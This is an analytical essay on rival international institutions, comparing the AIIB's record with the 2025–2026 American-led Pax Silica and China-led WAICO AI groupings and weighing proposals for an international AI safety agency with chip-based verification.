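Written rules are also weak evidence of enforcement. According to IGCC's *The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in a Fracturing Multilateral System*, campaign groups see loopholes in the AIIB's environmental and social safeguards. The bank's complaints mechanism had not registered any complaints from people affected by its projects, which campaigners take as a sign that it doesn't work. Part of the reason for the lack of complaints may be that those about co-financed projects often go to the partner bank.

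### When lenders cooperate

Banks with similar rules can still compete for borrowers. For *Pool or Duel?*, Clark (2021) interviewed officials and concluded that international organisations are more likely to pool resources when their leading members are geopolitical allies. Staff often arrange this cooperation with little supervision, but they design it to suit the most powerful members.

Cooperation of this kind can work against borrowers. If allies lead two banks, the banks can lend jointly under one set of conditions, which keeps a borrower from playing one off against the other. Co-financing may therefore remove the leverage that a second bank was supposed to give borrowers, though optimists tend to treat it as a good sign. In *Review*, an assessment of Clark's later book, Schmidtke (2025) describes these arrangements as bargains that shape which rules spread.

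Clark's finding makes the AIIB's record surprising, since China and the United States are not allies. *Partners and rivals?* (Dassler, Gerber-Helm and Heinzel 2025) found that the AIIB cooperated with older development banks on about half of its projects from 2016 to 2023. It cooperated less with the World Bank in countries that already had Belt and Road ties to China, but more with the Asian Development Bank in those countries and in more corrupt ones. The AIIB seems to seek the World Bank's help where China is less established, and may use the Asian Development Bank partly to reduce the risks of lending.

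The share of joint projects appears to have fallen over time. It was about two-thirds at the end of 2018, 55 per cent in mid-2019, and roughly half for the whole period to 2023. These figures come from different counts, but a decline is plausible because a new bank would need partners less as it gained experience. Some of the early cooperation may therefore have been temporary.

The New Development Bank cooperated much less at first, co-financing only 3 of its first 22 projects. *The Capability Paradox of Cooptation* (Dassler 2026) compares three pairs of challengers in global finance, including these two banks, and finds that incumbents drew the more capable challenger in each pair into closer cooperation. Incumbents have more to gain from taming a strong challenger and using its abilities. This suggests that a well-funded rival may do less damage than its size implies, if the incumbent's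 members are willing to work with it.

### Authority and the division of tasks

In regime complexes other than development banking, whether overlap does harm depends a good deal on two features. The first is whether the other institutions accept one body's authority to set rules. The second is how the institutions divide tasks, since a state can't easily replace one institution with another that does a different job.

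| | Institutions do different jobs | Institutions do similar jobs |
|---|---|---|
| One body leads | Financial regulation: states have little room to pick weaker rules | Peacekeeping: disputes arise, but the UN limits them |
| No body leads | Climate change: few substitutes, but nobody to settle conflicts | Biodiversity: the most room to pick and choose |

In financial regulation, more than twenty bodies under the Financial Stability Board set standards for matters such as banking and accounting. A government that dislikes the banking standards can't use the accounting body instead. In biodiversity, by contrast, several institutions make rules about the same plants and genes, and none can overrule the others.

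Researchers tested this framework on eight regime complexes, and the results mostly matched it. The main exception was the rescue of indebted euro countries. The lenders had overlapping tasks and no clear leader, but borrowers changed their policies more than the framework predicted because governments made the lenders work together. Good relations among powerful members can apparently make up for overlapping tasks and the lack of a clear leader.

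Development lending is fairly safe by these standards because the World Bank still has unusual authority, even though many banks do similar work. A rival that did the same job as an existing institution and rejected its authority would be more worrying. That situation may ease as the institutions specialise or one becomes dominant, but this could take years.

### Supplying benefits and imposing restraint

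Development banks mainly supply financing, so a second bank lets borrowers build more roads without taking away the ones the first bank paid for. Other institutions are useful because they restrain their members from actions such as selling missile parts or testing nuclear weapons. A second institution that makes rules on the same matter may let a state choose the weaker rule, which would leave less restraint than there was with only one institution.

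Development banks do impose some restraint through loan conditions and safeguards, but some studies have found that Western donors asked less of borrowers when they faced competition. A borrowing government would see this as better terms, while a campaigner against dams would see a weaker rule. Optimists and pessimists therefore disagree partly about whether the original conditions were worth keeping, and counting projects cannot settle that.

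A rival institution with weaker rules can still be useful if it brings in states that would otherwise accept no rules. Suppose a strict body reduces the danger from each member by 80 units and a laxer rival reduces it by 40. If three members leave the strict body for the rival, the total reduction falls by 120 units. If the rival also attracts four states that had been under no restraint, they add 160 units, for a net gain of 40. But if those four states could never have carried out the dangerous activity, their membership adds nothing, and the net effect is a loss of 120.

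The rival may also have the stricter rules, as the Ottawa Convention on landmines did. The danger then is that the states whose behaviour matters most will stay with the weaker rules, as the United States, China and Russia did.

There is little direct evidence on restraint, and it is less encouraging than the evidence on lending. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, a political scientist, found that nuclear arms control agreements had consistent rules and high compliance when they did different jobs around the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Compliance is weaker now that the institutions overlap more and none clearly leads. However, the end of the Cold War and new technology also helped break up the old arrangement, so the overlap may be as much a symptom as a cause. Tyler Pratt found weak compliance among the competing bodies that certify carbon offsets, as one would expect if sellers can look for an easier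 certifier.

The signalling argument is also harder to apply to institutions that restrain dangerous activities. Two lenders that quarrel for five years can still finance most of the good projects they missed. But if two rule-makers quarrel over a dangerous activity, a later compromise can't undo an accident that happened in the meantime. Founding a rival may show just as much resolve here, but the damage that Faude and Parizek accept as temporary, in return for a better bargain, could be permanent.

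Many institutions both provide benefits and impose restraint. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries use nuclear technology and inspects their facilities. A rival that offered similar help without inspections could attract members and weaken restraint. If an AI body supplied chips or models in return for obeying safety rules, a rival that supplied them without the rules could have the same effect.

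### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

The most useful test of how a second rule-maker affects restraint would follow the same states before and after it appeared. Researchers would need to know which states moved to the weaker rules, which had previously accepted no rules, and what each state then did. Inspection reports and records of accidents or prohibited sales would be better evidence than the texts of the rules. The optimists would be right about that field if most of the rival's members had previously accepted no rules and became more careful, and the pessimists would be right if capable states left stricter rules and took more risks.

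If rivals give challengers leverage, incumbents that faced a rival should have made larger or earlier reforms than incumbents that faced similar complaints but no rival. In the best-known case, private records of the World Bank's 2018 negotiations could show whether members raised China's votes because they feared losing business or influence to the AIIB. Evidence of such fears would support the leverage claim much more strongly than the two banks' joint projects do.

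## The American-led and Chinese-led AI groupings of 2025 and 2026

When China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, it was already a member of the banks it was challenging. But by mid-2025 it was absent from several of the main bodies in which governments discussed AI, and American export controls had kept it from buying the best chips since October 2022.

### The bodies without China

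Fourteen countries and the European Union launched the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020 to promote responsible AI, which they defined partly by shared democratic values. In 2023 the G7 countries began the Hiroshima process, and that October they published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In November 2024 the United States brought together a network of government institutes that test AI models for safety. Its ten founding members included Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union.

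China was outside all three bodies, but not for the same reason. It had no obvious way into the G7, which doesn't take applications, or the safety network, which began with a group of like-minded governments. But it doesn't seem to have applied to the Global Partnership, whose terms it could hardly have accepted without changing how it governs. In that case it was closer to a state declining the conditions of entry, although the founders presumably knew whom their conditions would keep out.

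China also took part in other talks on AI. Britain invited it to the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where China signed the same declaration as the United States. It had already backed UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, when the United States was not a member.

Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, China issued its Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles. In it, China asked states to respect other countries' sovereignty when supplying AI products abroad. The initiative had no members or staff, but it contained most of the ideas that China later built into an organisation.

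### China's proposal and the UN forum

On 26 July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, at an annual AI conference in Shanghai. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* lists training, research partnerships and shared open-source models among WAICO's attractions. Three days before Li's proposal, the Trump administration had published a plan to export American AI to its allies and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. China could not have designed WAICO in three days, so the two governments probably developed their plans separately.

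CGTN (2026), China's state-run English-language broadcaster, presents the proposal as a response to developing countries' calls to close the gap in access to digital technology. A commentary in the state newspaper *Economic Daily*, *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), complains that developing countries have far too little representation in AI governance and that the field is badly fragmented. The first complaint is mainly about the under-representation of countries other than China. Fragmentation is an odd reason to found another organisation, unless China expects the new one to absorb some of the existing ones.

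The UN was already setting up a universal forum when Li spoke. Its members had agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, and diplomats were still negotiating the details. The General Assembly established both in August 2025, but neither can make binding rules. The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence but do not prescribe policy. The dialogue lets every government discuss AI once a year, and it first met in Geneva in July 2026.

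China supported the UN plans, but the United States opposed giving international bodies more authority over AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected centralised control and global governance of AI.

China kept promoting WAICO alongside the UN process. Xi Jinping presented the idea to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies in South Korea on 1 November 2025, and by June 2026 the government was stepping up its preparations (Fudan University, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

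### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Its declaration covers the supplies that AI depends on, including critical minerals, energy, chips and data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August 2026.

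Pax Silica doesn't look like a direct response to WAICO. China had used its hold over critical minerals to retaliate in the tariff war that Donald Trump began in 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral in August 2026. That gave Washington enough reason to organise its suppliers, whether or not China founded an AI organisation.

The Pax Silica declaration is not binding. Members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, and Washington wants them to coordinate export controls and rely less on its adversaries. It describes the group as being for trusted partners, which makes it a closed club in practice.

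In June 2026 a larger group of 35 countries signed an AI Opportunity Statement, which is mainly about spreading the use of AI and building the infrastructure for it. The signatories include Pax Silica members and other countries that want to work with the United States on AI. According to TechCentral, they agreed only on a "common purpose" and a "shared vision", so a country could sign without giving anything up.

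### The June restriction on American models

In June 2026 the Trump administration made its own offer less attractive. On 2 June Trump asked AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for 30 days of cybersecurity testing before release. On 12 June the administration blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, on national security grounds. In response, Anthropic suspended access to both models worldwide, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The administration lifted the ban before the end of the month.

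The ban applied to allies and other countries alike. A government that had joined Pax Silica to secure American technology could see that membership didn't guarantee access to the best models, one of the strongest reasons to join such a club.

The argument that Washington held a "kill switch" over other countries' technology spread quickly in Europe, and AI companies in Asia used the episode to advertise their own products. On 16 July Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable instructing American diplomats to argue that a short pause or testing period was not a kill switch, and that building a rival AI system from scratch was a waste of money.

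Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the ban proved that the United States had such a switch and would use it. His colleague Aura Salla objected to relying on access that could be "switched off overnight by a foreign government". The European Union still signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, thirteen days after the ban began. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says that signing supports Europe's own "tech sovereignty" because it should make chip supplies more secure. The EU evidently wanted to depend less on the United States but thought it would lose by staying out.

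### The signing of the WAICO agreement

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July. By mid-August, WAICO had 38 members.

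China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). *Economic Daily* reports that China was the first member to ratify, which means none of the other 37 had done so almost four months after the ceremony. The membership count was also still 38, so the early rush to join had stopped, unless Chinese officials were counting only founders.

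The fullest English-language account of the agreement is *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China. Any state may join WAICO. A Council of members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit non-member states and international organisations as observers and set up working groups.

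SESEC's account does not cover how the Council votes, who pays, or how many ratifications the agreement needs to take effect. If the Council works by consensus, any member can block a decision China wants. If votes are weighted by contributions and China pays most of the budget, WAICO could resemble the AIIB, where China has a veto. In November Chinese officials still spoke of preparing the organisation, which suggests that the agreement had not yet taken effect.

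WAICO's planned work is mostly training people, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a regional communications body of post-Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's functions. Harmonising standards could matter more than the training, because a country that adopts Chinese technical standards will find Chinese products easier to buy.

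| Grouping | What it offers | What it asks of members | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | Joint projects and investment in AI supply chains | Cooperation on supply chains and distance from rival initiatives | Nothing binding under its declaration |
| AI Opportunity Statement | Closer ties with the United States on AI | A statement of shared aims | Nothing |
| WAICO | Training, technology partnerships and open-source projects | No known political condition | Its own programme, through the Council |
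| UN dialogue and panel | A universal forum and scientific assessments | UN membership for the dialogue | Nothing binding |

It is doubtful whether WAICO meets Morse and Keohane's definition of contested multilateralism, which requires rules that conflict with the incumbent institution's rules or significantly modify them. WAICO has few known rules so far, and a country could take part in its training courses while following the Global Partnership's principles. The main current incompatibility comes from Washington's demand that its partners stay away from rival initiatives.

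### How Guey and colleagues classify WAICO

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, written in June 2026 before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues compared the proposed organisation with fourteen other AI governance bodies and documents. For each, they recorded who could join, how much organisational structure it had, and which principles it emphasised.

The researchers summarised the principles in an index. They scored each document 0, 0.5 or 1 on five themes, then added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracted those for rights and safety. A high score means more emphasis on sovereignty and development.

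| Body or document | Who can join | Index |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 |
| BRICS statement on AI | A club | +2.0 |
| China's 2023 initiative | Any state | +1.5 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Any state | +1.0 |
| UN dialogue and panel | Any state | 0.0 |
| Global Partnership on AI | States with shared values | −1.0 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | States with shared values | −1.5 |
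| EU AI Act | A region | −2.0 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combine universal membership with an emphasis on sovereignty and development. They see this as the start of a second pole in AI governance.

The conclusion depends on the cutoff score. UNESCO's recommendation is also open to every state, has a positive score and gets the highest mark for development. Excluding it requires a cutoff between +1.0 and +1.5. Such a cutoff is partly justified because the index adds three themes and subtracts only two. A document that gave full weight to all five would score +1.0, so a small positive score needn't mean that rights and safety come second.

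Other limits are harder to overcome. Guey and colleagues did not test whether independent coders would give the same scores. They scored WAICO from a founding statement and several of the others from negotiated legal texts, and states tend to promise more in announcements than in treaties. They also chose only fifteen cases from more than a hundred, including a European law and several declarations, which are not organisations a state can join.

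### Their predictions and the member lists

Guey and colleagues made three predictions that the signatures now allow others to check. SESEC names 37 of the 38 members.

They correctly expected most members to be developing countries that were largely absent from Western-led bodies. The list includes 13 African countries, 5 from Latin America and the Caribbean, and no OECD members. But the prediction was safe, because reports about which regions China had invited were already circulating when they made it.

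They also expected WAICO to have no values test. SESEC's account also supports this, though the prediction mostly repeats what China had promised. Opening WAICO to any state still excludes Taiwan, which China does not regard as a state.

The third prediction was that few countries would belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI. The Partnership had 44 members when it merged with the OECD's work on AI in 2024. Only three of them, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, are on WAICO's list, so the prediction holds.

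Only six of the Partnership's 44 members were outside the OECD, and three of those six have joined WAICO. They had already met the Partnership's conditions, so exclusion by a values test can't explain why they joined. Kenya, a founding member of the safety network, has also joined WAICO. For these countries, WAICO seems to supplement the Western-led bodies, much as the AIIB supplemented the World Bank.

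### Kazakhstan and the letter asking states to choose

Membership of both WAICO and Pax Silica is rarer. In August Reuters called Kazakhstan the only country known to have joined both, and in October the Associated Press still described it as a rare example in *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (ABC News, 2026). None of Pax Silica's seven founders is among WAICO's 37 named members, and neither is India, the United Arab Emirates or any EU country. At least one country belongs to both, but a firm total would require the names of all of Pax Silica's signatories and of WAICO's one unnamed member.

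Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica and signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told the Associated Press that "everyone is hedging". Kazakhstan has critical minerals and cheap electricity, which both sides want. It has signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a group of data centres. Chinese direct investment in the country reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

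This alarmed American officials. The State Department drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, which Reuters saw and reported on 17 August. The officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and warned that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives", though they did not name China or WAICO.

The draft had no date, and Reuters could not find out when the department meant to send it. The department had still not sent it when The Next Web published *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* later that month, and it is unclear whether it did so afterwards.

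By October this mattered less, because the department had publicly taken much the same position. It told the Associated Press that a country could not be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision. The word "substantively" allows exceptions. Washington could treat Kazakhstan's signature in Shanghai as symbolic and keep access to Kazakh minerals. Expelling Kazakhstan would show that the threat was serious, but Washington would lose a supplier that Pax Silica was partly meant to secure.

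China's embassy in Washington replied that the two countries should use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out that the United States already has a network of allies, whereas China has to win countries over. China therefore gains from dual membership, which makes the embassy's position easy to take. Every American partner that joins WAICO makes the organization look less like a Chinese bloc.

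China's openness may have limits too. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to some of China's leading models. If it restricted access, WAICO's members could be in the position that Europeans complained about in June.

Southeast Asian countries have not joined either grouping as a bloc. Singapore helped to found Pax Silica and is not on WAICO's list, although it has often tried to avoid choosing between the United States and China. Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam and Brunei have joined WAICO.

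### Which view of rival institutions fits

China proposed WAICO almost five months before Pax Silica existed, so exclusion from Pax Silica can't explain the proposal. The possible causes are the earlier Western-led bodies, the chip controls and China's own ambitions.

The blocked-reform view fits WAICO poorly. It begins with a failed attempt to change an institution from inside, but reform was making progress at the UN, the main body on AI to which China belonged. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries with AI, with more than 140 co-sponsors, and two months later members agreed to create the panel and the dialogue. A supporter of the view could plausibly answer that China expected American opposition to keep the UN weak, but China proposed WAICO before the UN bodies had a chance to work.

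The view that outsiders seek entry or stay out doesn't explain China's behaviour well either. There is no sign that China spent years trying to join the Global Partnership or the safety network before it proposed an alternative. But WAICO is not yet strong evidence against this view, because founding it has cost little so far. It has a treaty, a headquarters and one known ratification, but no public budget comparable to the capital of a development bank.

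China best fits the view that rising powers build their own institutions in any case. It had a seat in a universal forum and still wanted an organisation headquartered in Shanghai, with an agenda it had largely written. SESEC similarly sees WAICO as the result of years of Chinese work on an alternative system. Training programmes and common standards would also help Chinese companies sell their products, whatever Western governments did.

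However, the chip controls and the Western-led bodies came first, so we can't tell from the order of events whether China's ambition alone would have been enough for it to found a rival body. If the United States had never restricted chips and the Global Partnership had admitted China in 2020, China would probably still have founded something like WAICO, but perhaps later and with less support. The restrictions made it much easier for China to argue against American control of AI.

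The other members' decisions to join need a different explanation. Most of them had no comparable invitation from the United States, and joining WAICO required little more of them than signing. Kazakhstan, however, had offers from both sides and accepted both. The EU joined the American group despite strong complaints about American conduct, as Gruber's argument about the disadvantages of being left out would predict.

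## Whether a closed AI agency would produce a competing bloc

Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO conducts inspections, but several people have proposed an agency that would set limits on dangerous AI work, such as very large training runs, and check that companies and governments obeyed them. The proposals differ most over which countries should belong at the start.

### The membership proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for a global coalition of democracies in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He had described a similar strategy in 2024. Members would share advanced chips and chipmaking machines and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another against hostile uses of AI, and refuse to use AI for repression at home.

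Amodei wants to make joining the coalition steadily more attractive and staying out less so, which is Gruber's go-it-alone power used as deliberate policy. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit other countries willing to meet its standards. He hopes the whole world will eventually join, but his plan doesn't depend on it, so a competing bloc would disappoint him without meaning that the coalition had failed. He expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, and thinks a country three years behind might be almost helpless. He wants democracies to be able to contain any repressive governments that stay outside.

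Jordan Ryan replied the same month in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026). He accepts Amodei's account of the dangers but not the closed membership. He argues that a biological weapon designed with the help of an AI model would threaten people everywhere, so inspectors need access wherever the risks are, including in countries the coalition distrusts. He also argues that governments are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. Ryan points out that Amodei compares AI with nuclear weapons but largely ignores the institutions of the nuclear age, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. He wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification, and a body broader than any coalition to certify the most dangerous systems.

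Ryan doesn't explain how to get the United States to accept such a body, and one of his own examples is discouraging. In 2001, after years of talks, the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention already had a very broad membership, but that had not produced verification.

Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project with companies. The last of the project's five phases would be agreements with adversaries. Belfield also proposes an International AI Agency to certify each country's domestic regulation, and a Secure Chips Agreement that would bar countries without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. He thinks this is practical because many steps in making AI chips depend on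 only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He admits that the scheme would make much less sense if better algorithms reduced the need for chips.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement led jointly by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence could well cause human extinction. The two governments would be the first members of an Executive Council that could grow later. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored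 facility. Because the two governments don't trust each other, each would also verify compliance by its own means. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to join, some for the benefits and others because of sanctions, but they acknowledge the political will does not yet exist.

On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a universal framework within a year and to include independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he called in the Security Council for common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of verifying risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to continue the effort.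 Those calling for a universal framework also want different things from it. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the summit that every country should be able to build AI on its own terms, which would be hard to combine with strict limits on training.

### The Paris Call

Two weeks before the Barbados summit, a small group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security without the United States or China. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day, the list in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed.

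The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public collection of non-sensitive test results, and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise to be able to shut down their models, even during training. But the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it is too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the US government, Google and Meta didn't sign.

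Even the published texts differ. The French and Dutch versions list verification among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian version leaves it out. (The Canadians may simply have posted an earlier draft.)

The Paris group could help develop tests that many countries accept. It can't limit the largest training runs, because most of them take place in the United States and China.

### What "competing bloc" can mean

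People use "competing bloc" for three different outcomes. One is a rival organisation with its own members, staff and agenda. Another is a rival technology supply, which lets outsiders get chips, models or computing capacity without help from the agency's members. The third is a conflict between safety rules, where one set permits what another forbids.

These outcomes don't have to occur together. Chinese companies were supplying open-weight models to the world before WAICO existed. WAICO has few known rules so far, although a Chinese official said in 2025 that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business. Those guidelines might match other countries' rules or contradict them. Rules can also conflict without any new organisation, as when the United States and the European Union regulated genetically modified crops differently while both belonged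 to the WTO.

A rival organisation need not prevent an agency from verifying limits on AI. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil, which both objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, created a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. The IAEA then agreed to inspect alongside it, so international inspectors could still see what the two countries were doing. A Chinese-led AI body that accepted the same limits and admitted the same inspectors as the original agency would do little harm, and might attract some countries that would never join an American-led one.

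A rival technology supply is more dangerous if it includes chips that nobody monitors. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs that reach 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100 chips running at about half their peak speed would take roughly four years to reach that threshold, while ten thousand would take less than three days. The Center for a New American Security estimates that smugglers took many times that number into China in 2024, so a small fraction of one year's smuggling could be enough for a banned run. An agency that monitors 95 per cent of all chips could therefore still fail because of the remaining 5 per cent, whereas a development bank that makes 95 per cent of all loans would face little threat from its competitors.

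A rival supply of chips also weakens the agency's bargaining position, because the agency can no longer trade chips for inspections. Open-weight models weaken it less, because existing ones are already widely available and the agency could oversee new ones as long as it could monitor the chips companies used to train them.

The effect of conflicting rules depends on what they cover. Countries could disagree about privacy or the labelling of AI-generated pictures without affecting the agency's main job. But if one bloc banned training runs above a certain size and another allowed them, developers could move to the second bloc, or companies already there could overtake those in the first. This is the clearest case of a second rule-maker removing restraint instead of adding benefits.

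An agency that only tested models and shared the results could survive all three outcomes fairly well. An agency that had to enforce a worldwide limit could survive a rival organisation, but probably not a large unmonitored supply of chips or a rule that let others exceed the limit.

### How outsiders might react to four designs

The table applies the questions in Morse and Keohane's decision tree, with some changes, to four possible agencies. The last row is inferred from earlier cases and current policies, since nobody has tried any of these designs.

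| | Closed allied club | Club with published entry standards | US–China core | Universal body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it block a capable state? | Yes, China | Only if the state can't or won't meet the standard | No, but Europe, India and Japan have too little say | No, but the United States may decline to join |
| Could that state supply the benefit itself? | Models, yes; the best chips, not yet | The same, for China | Only partly | Yes, with its allies |
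| Would members believe a threat to build a rival? | Yes | Yes, from China | Mostly not | Yes |
| Who could veto admission? | Any member, and the United States in practice | Nobody if admission is automatic; any member if it requires consensus | The United States or China | Nobody, though members might veto strict rules |
| Likely reaction (inference) | China expands its own organisation and supply; most others join the club or deal with both sides | China might accept technical standards but would refuse political ones | Most states join and ask for more influence | Nearly all join a weak agreement; the strongest states keep using smaller groups |

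A closed allied club is the design most likely to produce a bloc. Members would believe China's threat to build a rival. Giving China advanced chips or a say in Western AI policy might prevent one, but the American government would probably veto either on security grounds. The second view's best counterexample, China's long wait to enter the world trade system, is not very reassuring, because China needed foreign markets and had good reason to expect admission. A rival organisation is easy to predict now that WAICO exists, but it is much less certain that a closed agency would lead WAICO to adopt conflicting safety rules. China has its own reasons to fear dangerous AI, and could impose strict limits at home while refusing foreign inspectors.

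Most other outsiders would probably not follow China into a separate bloc. Countries that need chips would have much the same reason to join the agency as the EU had to sign the Pax Silica declaration. Poorer countries would take whatever help either side offered.

Published standards would make a difference only if meeting them led to admission. An AI agency that published its standards but admitted countries only by consensus, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does, would still be a closed club. The content of the standards matters too. China could in principle meet Belfield's condition of certified regulation, but it couldn't meet Amodei's condition on repression without changing how it governs.

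China would also have to believe the offer. If it opened its data centres to inspectors in return for chips, the United States might then tighten its export controls for some unrelated reason, and China would have revealed a great deal for nothing. The Trump administration has given China reason to be suspicious. It relaxed its chip controls in December 2025, then tightened them again just before the two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

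A US–China core avoids this problem at the start, because both countries would help to write the rules. Their recent talks make the idea a little less remote than it was when Scher and colleagues proposed it. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press, 2026). In Shenzhen they agreed on "minimum guardrails", and Bessent said the two leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). But neither government has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Setting up an incident channel is also a much smaller commitment than allowing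 Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

Other countries would resent a council of two, but they would have few alternatives if the United States and China both refused to sell them chips outside the agreement. Gruber's argument suggests that most would join and complain, and some might take their complaints to the UN. A few would have leverage, such as the Netherlands through ASML. Taiwan is a harder case. An agency that tracked new chips would need access to Taiwan's factories, which make most of the world's most advanced chips, but Beijing would not accept Taiwan as a member.

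The main danger for a US–China core is a split between the two countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if both halted development without worldwide enforcement, the next-closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. If China left the agreement, it would catch up with the United States in about six months. A split would therefore do far more damage than a rival institution founded by other states.

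A universal body would be open to every state, but the most capable one may decline to join. The American government rejected global governance of AI in 2025, and nothing in the Shenzhen agreement suggests that it would accept UN inspectors. If it did join, it would probably still do its serious business with allies, as Zürn expects of established powers when every state has one vote. Formal membership may also overstate how many countries take part. Natorski (2025) observes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most important international work on AI. A universal body could still help states agree on definitions and tests, but its rules would probably be too weak to limit the leading developers.

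### The case for a closed start

A small group can move faster than a large one. Governments took fifteen years to agree on China's entry into the world trade system, and AI could become far more dangerous much sooner than that. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that a small group can also adopt stricter rules and admit others later. These are good reasons to start with a few countries, but those countries have to be ones that control the danger. If the United States and its allies alone capped the size of training runs, Chinese developers would soon catch up, and the allies would have to drop the cap or fall behind. Requirements for testing and security are better suited to a closed club because they delay members much less than a cap would.

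Allies are also more willing to trust one another with secrets. Tests of whether a model can help design a weapon may produce information that should not spread, and inspectors could learn about chip designs or a company's research. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their own proposal. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warn that monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult, although they think the major powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced AI.

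Limiting what inspectors can see could partly address the problem. Belfield describes a proposal for auditors to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing. A broad agency could monitor chips this way while a smaller group of allies kept the results of its weapons tests to itself. But the broad agency would know how much computing power went into a model without knowing what the model could do, so it might miss a dangerous model trained with little computing power.

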